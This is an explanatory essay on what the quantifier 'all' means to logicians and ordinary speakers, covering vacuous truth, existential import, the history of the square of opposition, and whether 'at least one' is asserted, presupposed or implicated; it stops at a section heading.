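# What "all" means: how logicians and ordinary speakers differ on zero, one, two or more

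## What "all" says, presupposes and suggests

"All" is a quantifier, a word like "some", "most", "no" or "both" that specifies how much of a group has a property. Logicians and ordinary English speakers use "all" the same way when the group is large, but differ when it is very small, and most of all when it is empty.

If a speaker owns five hats and every one is green, nobody would dispute her sentence "All my hats are green". If she owns only two hats, both green, the sentence still seems accurate, though "both my hats" would be more usual. If she owns only one hat and it is green, "all" is odd, and a listener who later learned there was only one might feel slightly misled. If she owns no hats, a logician will call the sentence true, but other people may call it false or refuse to call it either.

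They differ on the sentence's truth conditions, meaning the circumstances in which it is true. Linguists call the noun phrase after the quantifier the restrictor, and it picks out the things to count. Here the restrictor is "my hats", and it is empty when the speaker owns no hats.

Much of the literature uses "every" where this example has "all". Knowlton and colleagues, in the journal *Linguistics and Philosophy*, note that theorists often assume "every", "each" and "all" share a single meaning. This assumption is convenient for questions about empty restrictors, but it is less safe for the question of whether one hat is enough, because "all my hats" has a plural noun and "every hat of mine" has a singular one.

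### Two ways to write "all"

Logicians have two standard notations. One goes back to Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic in the 1870s:

∀x(Ax → Bx)

One notation for "All my hats are green" is ∀x(Ax → Bx), which means "for every thing x, if x is an A, then x is a B", where A stands for "is one of my hats" and B for "is green". Another treats "all" as a relation between two sets, A ⊆ B, meaning that the set of As lies inside the set of Bs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) gives both, along with a numerical version, |A − B| = 0, meaning that the number of As that are not Bs is zero.

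Frege's formula is true of a hatless speaker because the conditional "if x is one of her hats, then x is green" holds for every object x. Logicians use a weak kind of "if", in which Ax → Bx is false only when Ax is true and Bx is false. Her kettle is not one of her hats, so Ax is false and the conditional holds. The same goes for her cat, her neighbour's red beret and every other object, because she has no hats.

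Set notation shows more directly that "all A are B" is true when A is empty. A ⊆ B fails only if some member of A lies outside B, and an empty set has no members. Logic notes from Princeton University define the empty set as the only set that all other sets contain.

A universal statement that holds only because there is nothing for it to apply to is vacuously true. *What If There Aren't Any?*, a page from a University of Texas logic course, gives the example of a calico cat named Lucy who has won every game of solitaire she has ever played. Lucy has never played solitaire, so the statement is vacuously true, but "There is a solitaire game that Lucy has won" is false. "All" is usually stronger than "some", but with an empty restrictor it commits the speaker to less. This is because "Some As are Bs" is written ∃x(Ax ∧ Bx), "there is a thing that is an A and a B", and the "and" requires an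 A to exist, unlike the arrow in the formula for "all".

On the textbook reading, a speaker with no hats can therefore truthfully say both "All my hats are green" and "All my hats are red". These statements do not contradict each other, because the denial of "All my hats are green" is "Some hat of mine is not green", which is false if the speaker has no hats. University of Alberta's *Vacuously true statements*, which uses three-hundred-year-old students as its example, warns that such cases only seem to break the law of contradiction.

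Textbook logic does require something to exist. According to the Open Logic Project's *Building blocks of FOL* (first-order logic, the system with ∀ and ∃), the domain, or collection of things under discussion, must have at least one member. A domain of kettles and cats satisfies this rule, so the rule doesn't guarantee that there are any hats. A ∀ statement can also be true when the domain has only one member. In the chapter's example, the domain contains only the Eiffel Tower, so "for every x, x is in Paris" is true, although "Everything is in Paris" would be a misleading translation into English.

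### Three readings, by size of group

The truth conditions for "all" can require at least one A. Westerståhl's *The traditional square of opposition and generalized quantifiers* uses ∅ ≠ A ⊆ B, which means that the set of As is not empty and lies inside the set of Bs. A statement has existential import if its truth guarantees that the restrictor, here A, is not empty. Aristotle's "all" had existential import. The truth conditions could also require at least two As, so there are three possible readings, with a minimum of zero, one or two As. In the table, every hat the speaker owns is green, and only the number of hats varies.

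| Reading of "All my hats are green" | What it requires | 0 hats | 1 hat | 2 hats | 3 hats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-or-more | no hat that fails to be green | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| One-or-more | the same, and at least one hat | does not fit | fits | fits | fits |
| Two-or-more | the same, and at least two hats | does not fit | does not fit | fits | fits |

A single red hat in the collection would rule the sentence out on every reading. The readings differ only in the columns for zero and one hat. Those cases come up more often than one might expect, because an exception can leave a group with one member or none. On the zero-or-more reading, for example, someone who says "All except two of my pets are dogs" may own two cats and no other pets.

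"Does not fit" is deliberately vague. It could mean that the sentence is false of a hatless speaker, that it is neither true nor false, or that it is true but misleading. The answer depends on how the sentence conveys that there is at least one hat.

### Asserted, taken for granted or suggested

A speaker who says "All my hats are green" might be asserting that they own a hat. The sentence would then mean "I have at least one hat, and none of my hats is any colour but green". Owning a hat would be an entailment of the sentence, which means it must be true if the sentence is true, and a speaker with no hats would have said something false.

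She might instead be taking it for granted. A presupposition is information that a speaker treats as already settled, and that a sentence still conveys when someone negates it or turns it into a question. "The Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago stood up" reports that someone stood up and presupposes that the country has a prime minister. Bertrand Russell held that "The King of France is bald" is false, since it contains a false claim that there is such a king. The philosopher P. F. Strawson replied that with no king to talk about, such a sentence can be neither true nor false. His account leads to a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), on which a sentence S presupposes P if P is true whenever S is either true or false. So if P is not true, S has no truth value. The entry lists quantifiers among the expressions that trigger presuppositions, with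 the example "I have written to every headmaster in Rochdale", which presupposes that Rochdale has headmasters. On Strawson's account, the hatless speaker's sentence is neither true nor false.

Or she might only be suggesting it. This idea comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) starts from the gap at issue here, between logical symbols such as ∀ and their supposed English counterparts such as "all". Philosophers on both sides of the debate assumed that the symbols and the words differ in meaning. Grice thought this assumption was broadly mistaken and came from neglecting the conditions that govern conversation.

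Grice proposed that conversation is normally a joint effort, and that listeners assume it is. The underlying rule, which he called the cooperative principle, is that speakers should contribute what the conversation needs at that point. Under it he grouped more specific maxims: speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear and brief. The maxims matter most when a speaker seems to break one. In Grice's example, someone is asked how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and answers that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison seems irrelevant on its own. The listener assumes that it is relevant, looks for what would make it so, and concludes that the speaker thinks the friend might be tempted to steal.

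An implicature is what the speaker conveys in this way without saying it. Grice required that a listener be able to work it out by argument, even if she grasps it at once. In his general pattern, the listener reasons roughly as follows. The speaker has said p, and I have no reason to think that she is not cooperating. She could not be cooperating unless she believed q. She knows that I can see this, and she has done nothing to stop me from concluding q. So she means me to conclude q, or is at least willing to let me.

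The pattern applies fairly easily to hats if we assume that the zero-or-more reading gives the correct truth conditions. People know whether they own hats. If the speaker owned none, "I have no hats" would be shorter and far more informative, since on this reading it entails that all her hats are green, and also that they are all red and all made of glass. A cooperative speaker with no hats would have said that instead, so she presumably has a hat. On this account, if she has none, her sentence is true but misleading.

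The Texas course describes such a case, in which a pet shop owner promises that a parrot will repeat every word it hears, and the customer comes back furious after days of talking to a silent bird. If the parrot is deaf, the promise was vacuously true, but the customer still has a grievance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* makes the same distinction with a woman who answers "I have to work" when a man asks whether she is going to a party. If she does have to work but plans to go anyway, she may be guilty of misleading him, but not of lying.

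Some implicatures depend on the occasion, like that of the remark about prison. Others usually accompany particular words. "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all athletes do, because we would expect a speaker who knew that they all did to say "all". Linguists call this a scalar implicature. But the setting can change what the sentence suggests. Someone who says it in reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" is suggesting that she does not know about the rest.

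### Telling them apart

Linguists separate these kinds of content by checking whether an inference still holds when they negate the sentence or turn it into a question, and whether they can cancel the inference by adding a clause that denies it. The sentence "The knave stole most of the tarts", from the encyclopedia's presupposition entry, has all three kinds at once.

| What a listener gathers | Kind | Survives "not" and questions? | Can the speaker cancel it? |
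| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The knave took some tarts | entailment | no | no |
| There was a knave | presupposition | yes | no |
| The knave left some tarts | implicature | no | yes |

Someone who asks "Did the knave steal most of the tarts?" assumes that there is a knave, but not that he stole any tarts. A speaker can sensibly say "The knave stole most of the tarts; in fact, he stole them all", but not "The knave stole most of the tarts, but there was no knave".

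The last column of the table holds for plain statements. Inside a question or a negation, speakers can cancel a presupposition too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker asks whether the knave is the thief, then answers that he can't be, because the place has no knave. Potts, in a handout for a linguistics course at Stanford, describes two milder alternatives to cancelling. A speaker can suspend an inference ("some of the tarts, maybe all") or reinforce it ("some of the tarts, but not all"). Implicatures normally allow both.

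Now run the tests on "All my hats are green" and the inference that the speaker owns a hat.

Negation gives "Not all my hats are green". The inference survives, which points to a presupposition. But for "all" this test is nearly worthless. Even on the zero-or-more reading, to deny that all her hats are green is to claim that she has a hat of some other colour:

¬∀x(Ax → Bx) is equivalent to ∃x(Ax ∧ ¬Bx)

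So the hat follows from the negated sentence by logic alone, whether or not anyone presupposes it.

The question works better because it asserts nothing. Someone who asks "Are all your hats green?" seems to take for granted that the other person has hats, and a person without hats would more likely reply "I don't have any" than "yes". An if-clause behaves much the same way. "If all my hats are green, I'll have to borrow one for the funeral" still sounds like something a hat owner would say.

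Cancelling the inference that I have hats gives "All my hats are green; in fact, I have no hats". Most listeners will take this as a joke or a change of mind. It sounds much worse than "Some of my hats are green; in fact, they all are". Taken at face value, the results match the presupposition row of the table.

The word "my" complicates these tests. Westerståhl's truth conditions for possessives like "John's" include their own non-empty requirement, so "John's hats are green" is true only if John has at least one hat. "My hats" presumably works the same way, so the test results may be due to "my" rather than "all". A restrictor without a possessive can behave differently. A landowner who puts up a sign reading "All trespassers will be fined" can add that she hopes there will never be any, and nobody will think she has contradicted herself or told a joke.

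## Why logicians count "all" as true of nothing

The zero-or-more reading is fairly recent. For most of the history of logic, the standard "all" had existential import, so a speaker with no hats could not truthfully say that all her hats were green. Logicians changed their minds in the late nineteenth century, partly because of a problem with a diagram called the traditional square of opposition.

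### The square of opposition

The square has "Every A is B" at the top left corner, "No A is B" at the top right, "Some A is B" at the bottom left and "Some A is not B" at the bottom right. Four relations hold between these sentences.

| Relation | Where it holds | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictories | "Every A is B" and "Some A is not B"; "No A is B" and "Some A is B" | exactly one of the two is true |
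| Contraries | "Every A is B" and "No A is B" | they can't both be true, but can both be false |
| Subcontraries | "Some A is B" and "Some A is not B" | they can't both be false, but can both be true |
| Subalternation | from "Every A is B" to "Some A is B"; from "No A is B" to "Some A is not B" | if the top sentence is true, so is the one below it |

All of this works for someone who owns five hats. If two are green and three are red, the "every" and "no" sentences are both false and the two "some" sentences are both true.

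Aristotle explicitly stated only the contradictories and the contraries in the square, but the rest follows from them. If every A is B, then the contrary, "No A is B", is false, so the contradictory of that, "Some A is B", is true. Anyone who rejects the step from "every" to "some" must therefore also reject one of the relations Aristotle stated.

### What an empty restrictor does to it

Now take the speaker who owns no hats.

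1. "Some hat of mine is green" is false, because she has no hats.
2. Its contradictory, "No hat of mine is green", is therefore true.
3. By subalternation, "Some hat of mine is not green" is true as well.
4. So she owns a hat that isn't green, which contradicts the assumption that she owns none.

Yi (2025), in *Did Aristotle have a Doctrine of Existential Import?*, sets out a version of this objection as a theorem. These five claims can't all hold:

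- "Every A is B" implies "Some A is B".
- "Every A is B" and "Some A is not B" are contradictories.
- "Some A is B" implies that there is an A.
- "Some A is not B" implies that there is an A.
- It is not a truth of logic that there are As.

Suppose "Every A is B" implies "Some A is B", and suppose there are no As. Then "Some A is not B" is false, so its contradictory, "Every A is B", is true. It follows that "Some A is B" is true, which contradicts the assumption that there are no As. The existence of As would therefore be a truth of logic, whatever "A" stands for, even hats owned by a particular speaker.

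At least one item on the list must be rejected, and logicians have disagreed about which. Modern logicians reject the inference from "Every A is B" to "Some A is B". The medieval philosopher William of Ockham denied that "Some A is not B" requires an A to exist. Peter Abelard, two centuries earlier, denied that "Every A is B" and "Some A is not B" are contradictories. Augustus De Morgan, in the nineteenth century, excluded terms that apply to nothing, which let him keep everything else on the list.

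### Parsons's defence of the old square

The objection is so short that it is hard to believe logicians missed it for two thousand years. Terence Parsons argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997, now also credited to Graziana Ciola) that it did not apply to their version of the square. In *De Interpretatione*, Aristotle put "Not every A is B" in the bottom right corner, where later writers put "Some A is not B".

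With Aristotle's wording, the third step of the argument yields "Not every hat of mine is green". On the one-or-more reading, this is true when the speaker has no hats, because "Every hat of mine is green" requires a hat and so is false. The argument doesn't establish that there is a hat that isn't green, and all the relations in the table still hold.

The familiar wording came from Boethius, who translated Aristotle into Latin shortly after 500. His translation kept "not every", but his commentary, which included the diagram, used "Some man is not just". Abelard objected that if no humans existed, "Every human is human" and "Some human is not human" would both be false, so they could not be contradictories. Few logicians followed him. By the end of the fourteenth century they had settled instead on keeping the new wording and counting it as true when the restrictor is empty, which is consistent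 but makes for strange English. Paul of Venice, writing around 1400, gives "Some man who is a donkey is not a donkey" as a true sentence, because no man is a donkey.

Requiring the subjects of affirmative sentences to exist caused other problems. It makes "A rose is a flower" false in a winter without roses, and "All dodos are dodos" false today. Medieval logicians worried about the effect on science. Aristotle had held that "Every human is an animal" is a necessary truth and so true at all times. Under this requirement, that meant humans had always existed, but Christian doctrine put the first humans on the last day of creation. Ockham gave up the claim that such sentences are necessary. John Buridan kept it by reading the verb in scientific statements as covering all times, so that "every human" includes past and future humans and is never empty.

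Yi disputes Parsons's reading of Aristotle. In the *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle does use "Some A is not B", and in the *Posterior Analytics* he treats it as the same as "Not every A is B". He also accepts that a goat-stag, a creature he knew to be mythical, can be an object of knowledge as something that does not exist. By subalternation, some goat-stag is then an object of knowledge. Yi concludes that Aristotle did not think even "Some A is B" requires an A to exist. If Yi is right, Parsons is wrong about Aristotle, but Parsons's logical point stands, because the "not every" square is coherent whether or not Aristotle held it.

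### How the reading changed

Nineteenth-century textbooks taught a version of the system that did have a flaw. Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic*, widely used in Britain and America, included a rule called contraposition, which makes "Every A is B" equivalent to "Every non-B is a non-A". Buridan had already shown that the rule fails if "every" has existential import. "Every man is a being" is true, but "Every non-being is a non-man" is false, since there are no non-beings. Parsons points out that the textbook system was consistent only if no term was empty and no term applied to everything. De Morgan stated this assumption explicitly in 1847, but most authors seem not to have realised that they needed it.

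Many textbooks, including Pima Open's *Module 3*, credit the modern reading to George Boole, who turned logic into a kind of algebra. Edward Buckner, in The Logic Museum's *Existential import*, calls this a mistake, because Boole's 1847 system still allowed the step from "all" to "some". The logician Alonzo Church found the modern reading implicit in an 1871 paper by Arthur Cayley and explicit in an 1874 book by the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano.

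Brentano rewrote each statement form in the square of opposition as a claim about what exists. "Some man is sick" became "There is a sick man", and "All men are mortal" became "There is no immortal man". On this analysis, an "all" statement is only a claim that nothing of a certain kind exists. John Stuart Mill, who knew the logical literature of his day thoroughly, wrote to Brentano in 1873 that the suggestion was new to him.

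In his diagrams of 1881, John Venn represented "All X is Y" with two overlapping circles, shading the part of X outside Y to show that it is empty. The drawing doesn't show whether the overlap contains anything, so it leaves open whether there are any Xs. *The Problem of Existential Import* (Wu 1969) reports that Venn thought that in ordinary speech, "All X is Y" generally does imply that there are Xs, because people seldom discuss things they believe not to exist. But he saw exceptions, such as "Those who pass this examination are lucky men", which carries a tacit "if any such there be". He thought ordinary language was inconsistent on the point and that symbolic logic could avoid the difficulty with a uniform rule. John Neville Keynes, whose textbook compared four possible rules, preferred the one on which "Some X is Y" implies that there are Xs and "All X is Y" does not. He regarded the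 choice as partly a matter of convention, to be guided by ordinary usage and logical convenience.

### What the convenience consists of

The zero-or-more reading preserves the link between "all" and "no":

All my hats are green = No hat of mine is not green

If the speaker has no hats, the "no" sentence is true. If "all" required a hat, the "all" sentence would be false and the equivalence would fail. Making "no" require a hat as well would save the equivalence, but with odd results. Westerståhl's *Classical vs. modern squares of opposition, and beyond* gives the example of a party guest who reports that no girls in your class came. You tell him that there are no girls in your class. He shouldn't have put it that way if he knew this, but he has no reason to take it back. Taking it back would amount to saying that some girls in your class did come, and he knows that they didn't.

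A more direct argument comes from combining two groups:

All my hats and gloves are green = All my hats are green, and all my gloves are green

Suppose the speaker has five green hats and no gloves. Her hats and gloves together are five green things, so the sentence on the left is true, even if "all" requires at least one thing. If the two sides are equivalent, both parts of the right side must also be true, including "All my gloves are green". The law therefore requires "all" to be true of an empty group.

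A contributor to the forum thread *Simple riddle and Boolean logic* lists this law among several that existential import would break, and connects them with arithmetic. "All my hats are green" works like a long "and": this hat is green, and that hat is green, and so on. With no hats, the "and" has no parts, but it has to count as true, because adding the first green hat must give a true statement, and "false and true" is false. Mathematicians set the sum of no numbers at 0 and the product of no numbers at 1 for the same reason, since starting from any other value would give the wrong result.

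A defender of the one-or-more reading can consistently restrict the law for combined groups to cases where neither group is empty, but this makes reasoning more laborious. On the zero-or-more reading, anyone who knows that all her hats are green can conclude that all her straw hats are green. On the one-or-more reading, as Westerståhl notes, this step is valid only if the smaller group has members, so she would first have to establish that she has a straw hat. A proof with ten such steps would need ten such checks. Contraposition, which Buridan had to reject, is also valid on the zero-or-more reading without any special assumption.

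Logicians also want to be able to state laws before anyone knows whether they have instances, and sometimes when they know there are none. The usual example is Newton's first law, that all bodies free of impressed forces stay at rest or keep moving in a straight line at constant speed. By Newton's own law of gravitation, all bodies attract one another, so no body is free of forces. Writing F for "is free of forces" and G for "stays at rest or moves uniformly", the formula

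∀x(Fx → Gx)

is true when nothing is F, whereas the one-or-more reading would make the first law false.

The example is weaker than it looks. If no body is free of forces, the formula for "All bodies free of forces move in circles" is also true, and nobody thinks that is a law of physics. Newton's law concerns what a body would do if no force acted on it, and neither reading of "all" expresses that. Wu cites the philosopher Arthur Pap for much the same objection. The argument works better when the speaker doesn't know whether there are any cases, as in Venn's examination, or hopes there will be none. Pima Open uses a universal claim about deserters that is meant to ensure there aren't any, and an army can keep such a rule without first finding a deserter.

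Finally, anyone who wants "at least one" can add it:

∀x(Ax → Bx) ∧ ∃xAx

The result is the one-or-more reading, which reassures people who think the formula for "all" leaves something out. But the conversion also works in reverse, so it does not show that the zero-or-more reading is the better starting point. A logician whose "all" required at least one hat could express the weaker claim as "Either I have no hats, or all my hats are green", so both sides can still say everything they need to. The zero-or-more reading is simpler to build on, and Parsons describes one argument for it, the appeal to uninstantiated laws, as an argument from convenience of notation.

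### What it costs

The main cost is that "All As are B" no longer yields "Some As are B". That invalidates some arguments that logicians had accepted since Aristotle, such as the pattern with the medieval name Darapti:

Every C is B. Every C is A. So some A is B.

If C stands for centaurs, the argument is that every centaur has hooves and every centaur has hands, so something with hands has hooves. On the zero-or-more reading, both premises are true because there are no centaurs, but the conclusion may well be false. With existential import, the argument is valid because the premises are true only if a centaur exists.

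The square of opposition also loses every relation except contradiction. "All unicorns have horns" and "No unicorns have horns" are both true, so they are no longer contraries, and the two "some" sentences about unicorns are both false. Strawson tried to recover the other relations by holding that such sentences are neither true nor false.

Textbooks sometimes overstate the loss. C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford's *Symbolic Logic* (1932) lays it down that no "some" conclusion ever follows from "all" premises. Corcoran and Masoud (2014), in *Existential Import Today*, show that in standard first-order logic this is wrong, and prove exactly when the step is valid:

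∀x(A(x) → B(x)) implies ∃x(A(x) ∧ B(x)) if and only if ∃xA(x) is logically true

A(x) can be any condition the formal language can express. A sentence is logically true if it stays true whatever objects are in the domain and whatever the non-logical symbols stand for. So the step from "all" to "some" is valid only when logic alone guarantees that something satisfies A(x).

One half of the proof is easy. "There is an A" and "All As are B" together imply "Some A is B". If "There is an A" is a truth of logic, it adds no information, so "All As are B" implies "Some A is B" by itself.

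For the other half, suppose that "All As are B" implies "Some A is B". Then it also implies that there is an A. But its negation, "Some A is not B", implies that there is an A as well. Either "All As are B" or its negation must be true, so "There is an A" is true in every possible case, which makes it logically true.

The step from "every" to "some" is sometimes valid. For example, "Every number that is 0 equals its own double" implies "Some number is 0 and equals its own double", because first-order logic requires a name like "0" to stand for something. But "Every number that equals its own double is 0" does not imply "Some number equals its own double and is 0". Although the last two sentences are both true in ordinary arithmetic, logic does not fix the meaning of "+", which defines doubling, and on some interpretations nothing equals its own double.

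If the step is valid for one predicate B, it is valid for every predicate with the same restrictor. Validity depends on how the restrictor describes its group, and two descriptions of the same group can give different results. "Every even number precedes some odd number" does not imply "Some even number precedes some odd number" when a simple predicate letter stands for "even", since logic allows that letter to apply to nothing. If we replace "even" with "the sum of a number with itself", the step becomes valid, because adding a number to itself always gives something.

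Corcoran and Masoud prove that this happens generally. Whenever a formula picks out a group with at least one member, two other formulas pick out the same group, one that makes the step valid and one that makes it invalid. Replacing "x is Q" with "if anything is Q, then x is Q" gives the valid version. When there are Qs, exactly the Qs satisfy this condition. When there are none, the "if" part is false, so everything satisfies it. The domain is never empty, so something satisfies the condition in either case.

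None of this helps the hatless speaker, because it is not a truth of logic that she owns a hat. Corcoran and Masoud limit their results to formal languages and leave out what an English speaker might suggest by "every".

### More than a dispute about empty groups

So far the old and new squares seem to differ only over whether "all" requires at least one. Westerståhl argues that this is a side issue, and that the main difference lies in the relations along the sides. In the modern square, those relations come from putting "not" in different places. Starting from "All As are B", one can:

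- negate the whole sentence, which gives "Not all As are B" (outer negation);
- negate only the predicate, which gives "All As are non-B", or "No A is B" (inner negation);
- do both, which gives "Not all As are non-B", or "Some A is B" (the dual).

The same steps work for any quantifier. For example, the inner negation of "exactly five students passed" is "exactly five students failed", its outer negation is "the number who passed was not five", and its dual is "the number who failed was not five". These four sentences form a modern square but not a traditional one. The two at the top are not contraries, since five students in a class of ten can pass while the other five fail.

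One could restore the traditional relations by presupposing something about the size of the class, just as presupposing a non-empty restrictor restores them for "all". For "exactly five", speakers would have to presuppose that the class does not have exactly ten students, but as Westerståhl remarks, nobody who says that five students passed takes that for granted. For "at least six", they would have to presuppose a class of more than ten. In general, the square for "at least n + 1" has the traditional relations only if the group has more than 2n members. When n = 0, the group must have more than zero members, which is the old condition on "all". That condition sounds reasonable, but most conditions of this kind do not.

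Adding existential import to "all" doesn't by itself produce Aristotle's square either. If "all" means "there are As, and every one is B", its inner negation is "there are As, and none is B", which is stronger than Aristotle's "no". Its dual is "either there are no As, or some A is B", which nobody would offer as the meaning of "some".

One can also easily build squares that have all the traditional relations but make no linguistic sense. One such square has "at least five" at the top left, "no" at the top right, "some" at the bottom left and "at most four" at the bottom right. Every relation in the table holds, but "no" is not a negation of "at least five" in any interesting sense. Westerståhl concludes that the modern square captures a general pattern of negation in language, while debates about the traditional square rarely go beyond its original four quantifiers.

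This is a good reason for logicians to prefer the modern square, and it counts somewhat against building "at least one" into the meaning of "all". But a word's meaning doesn't have to fit a neat pattern. Westerståhl reports that most linguists, like Aristotle's medieval followers, take "all" and "every" to have existential import. He treats what the words mean in a particular language as an empirical question.

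## Whether "at least one" is asserted, presupposed or suggested

In 1988 the linguists Shalom Lappin and Tanya Reinhart introduced what became the usual test sentence in this debate: "Every American king lives in New York." It is a better test than "All my hats are green" because it has no "my", which may itself require that there be a hat, and because everyone knows that America has no kings, so ignorance can't explain a hesitant answer. The sentence is true on the textbook reading, but hardly anyone says so when asked. Most people answer "false" or decline to choose.

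There are five main explanations of the reaction. Two give "every" different truth conditions from the textbook's, and the other three keep the textbook's. In the table, A is the set of American kings and B is the set of people who live in New York.

| Account | True if | False if | With no American kings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aristotelian | ∅ ≠ A ⊆ B | A is empty, or some A is not a B | false |
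| Presuppositional | ∅ ≠ A ⊆ B | some A is not a B | neither true nor false |
| Textbook plus presupposition | A ⊆ B | some A is not a B | true, but the speaker has wrongly taken kings for granted |
| Textbook plus implicature | A ⊆ B | some A is not a B | true, but the speaker has suggested that there may be kings |
| Textbook plus processing | A ⊆ B | some A is not a B | true, but the listener has nowhere to start checking |

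If America did have kings, all five would give the same answer: false if any king lived outside New York, and true otherwise.

### If the speaker asserts it

Anyone who says that every American king lives in New York seems committed to there being an American king. On the Aristotelian account, she asserts this as part of her sentence, so the sentence is true only if there is an American king. There isn't one, so the sentence is not true, and a statement that is not true is false. In the account's favour, this matches the answer many people give and allows the inference from "every" to "some". Few recent writers defend the account, but the philosopher Julius Moravcsik did in 1991.

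Stanley Peters and Dag Westerståhl object to what the account implies about negation. If "Every American king lives in New York" is false because there are no American kings, then "Not every American king lives in New York" should be true. They think this is highly counterintuitive, because the negated sentence seems to say that an American king lives somewhere else. A defender can reply that "not every" normally suggests "some", so the negated sentence would sound wrong when there are no American kings, even if it were true. This reply is fair, but it uses an implicature to explain away an awkward judgment, as defenders of the textbook reading do with "every".

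Sentences about what people want cause more trouble for the view that "at least one" is asserted. In *On Describing*, Schoubye (2011) discusses the sentence "Hans wants the ghost in his attic to be quiet". This can be true even if Hans doesn't want there to be a ghost. But if "The ghost is quiet" asserted that there is a ghost, then wanting it to be true would include wanting a ghost. Schoubye argues that the problem affects determiners in general, the class of words that includes "the", "a" and "every". A hotel manager who wants her staff to answer every complaint within a day, for instance, is not hoping for complaints.

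A similar argument uses "every" twice:

1. In every class, the professor responded to every question the students asked.
2. In every class, the students asked some questions, and the professor responded to every one.
3. In several classes, the students asked no questions.

On the Aristotelian account, the first two sentences have the same truth conditions, because "every question" already requires a question in each class, so both should contradict the third. But only the second does. A speaker can say the first and then add the third without taking anything back.

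This example is less decisive than it looks, because the same thing happens with "most". "In every class, the professor responded to most of the questions" also seems compatible with a few classes where nobody asked a question, yet nearly everyone agrees that "most of the questions" requires there to be some. Perhaps listeners limit "every class" to the classes where someone asked something. If they do that for "most", they could do it for "every" as well, and then the example shows little about either word.

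Sentences with "every" under "no" give mixed evidence for the Aristotelian account. Suppose that nine professors each left some of their students' questions unanswered, and a tenth was asked none. "No professor answered every question her students asked" seems true. The textbook reading makes it false, because the tenth professor had no questions to answer and so counts as having answered every one. The Aristotelian account does better, because it makes the sentence true. But it also makes the sentence true if none of the ten professors was asked a question, although the sentence then sounds like a complaint about people who did nothing wrong. Elbourne (2018) makes the related argument that Russell's theory of "the", on which a speaker asserts existence, gives the wrong truth conditions for sentences with "the" under "no". Elbourne also notes that recent detailed work on "the" has tended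 to reject Russell's theory in favour of presupposition.

### If the speaker takes it for granted

Strawson would reject the last step of the Aristotelian argument, from "not true" to "false". He would say that neither the test sentence nor its denial has a truth value, as with the King of France. Franciska de Jong and Henk Verkuyl in the 1980s, and Molly Diesing in 1992, treated the requirement that the restrictor not be empty as part of the meaning of "every".

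Several tests support the idea that speakers take the kings' existence for granted. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* describes one, which is to reply "Hey, wait a minute". If someone says "I'm picking my guru up at the airport", you can answer "Hey, I didn't know you had a guru", but hardly "Hey, I didn't know you were going to the airport", because that is what the speaker was telling you. Similarly, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know America had kings" is a natural reply to the test sentence, but "I didn't know they lived in New York" is not a natural way to continue the objection.

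Questions are again a better test. Bott, Schlotterbeck and colleagues, in *Neglect-Zero Effects in the Interpretation of Quantifiers and Disjunction*, asked German speakers questions such as "Is every square blue?" and then showed them pictures of coloured shapes. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "odd question". When the picture had no squares, they chose "odd question" about 90% of the time. They also answered faster than in any other condition, typically in under 1.5 seconds. This makes sense if people check for squares before they look at the colours, although the task itself required them to find the squares first.

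There is also a grammatical argument for presupposition. English allows "There are some kings in New York" and "There are no kings in New York", but not "There is every king in New York". Linguists call words that fit this frame, such as "some" and "no", weak, and words that don't, such as "every", strong. The difference is hard to explain by truth conditions alone. Edward Keenan found that "either zero or else more than zero" fits the frame and "either all or else not all" does not, although both produce trivially true sentences. Zucchi, in *The Ingredients of Definiteness and the Definiteness Effect*, argues that de Jong and Verkuyl were right to separate the two classes by what they presuppose.

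The presuppositional account has trouble with sentences like "I did all the work I had to do" and "Everyone who needed a tetanus shot came in yesterday". A nurse could put the second in a routine report even if nobody had needed a shot. The linguist von Fintel (2004), in *The Syntactic Roots of Discourse Cohesion*, takes these examples from Diana Cresti and accepts that they count against the account as it stands. He thinks the most promising repair is Strawson's idea that such phrases presuppose existence only when they are the topic, or what the sentence is about. The nurse's sentence would be about yesterday's work at the clinic, while the test sentence would be about American kings. The repair is hard to test because the clearest position that can't be a topic is after "there is", where "every" is ungrammatical.

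Strawson himself found another difficulty. Someone trying to sell an item tells a buyer that the lodger next door has offered twice as much, but there is no such lodger. The buyer can correctly reply "That's false", and Strawson thought it would be a lame defence for the seller to say that the question of truth doesn't arise. Raclavský notes in *Semantic Concept of Existential Presupposition* that after 1964 Strawson accepted that some sentences of this kind may be false.

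Von Fintel offers an explanation that preserves the truth-value gap. As Yablo reports it, people reject such a sentence as false when it misdescribes the world in a second way, independent of the failed presupposition. There is no lodger, but it is also true that nobody next door has made an offer. "Lives in New York" may work similarly, since one could search the city and find no American king. If so, people can answer "false" even though the sentence has no truth value, so their answers are weaker evidence for the Aristotelian account than they seem. The explanation also implies that people should answer "false" less often to "Every American king is bald", which gives them no place to search.

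The objection that did most damage to Strawson concerns his logic. He wanted to save the traditional square of opposition, and to do so he redefined entailment: one statement entails another if there is no case in which the first is true and the second is false. Cases where either lacks a truth value don't count. Terence Parsons, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats an objection that Timothy Smiley published in 1967. His example uses chimeras, but kings will do:

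1. No New Yorker is an American king.
2. So no American king is a New Yorker.
3. So every American king is a non-New-Yorker.
4. So some American king is a non-New-Yorker.
5. So some non-New-Yorker is an American king.

The first line is true. The next three are about American kings, so they have no truth value. The last is false, because it is about non-New-Yorkers, who do exist, and none of them is an American king. No single step goes from truth to falsity, and each is valid by Strawson's definition. But anyone who follows all four steps ends up believing that there is an American king.

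A stricter definition would require a true premise to guarantee a true conclusion. The chain then fails at its first step, because the first line is true and the second is not. But "No A is B" also no longer entails "No B is A", which is one of the traditional rules that Strawson's definition was meant to preserve. A linguist who only wants to describe English can accept that loss, use the stricter definition, and still hold that the test sentence is neither true nor false.

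### If the sentence is true anyway

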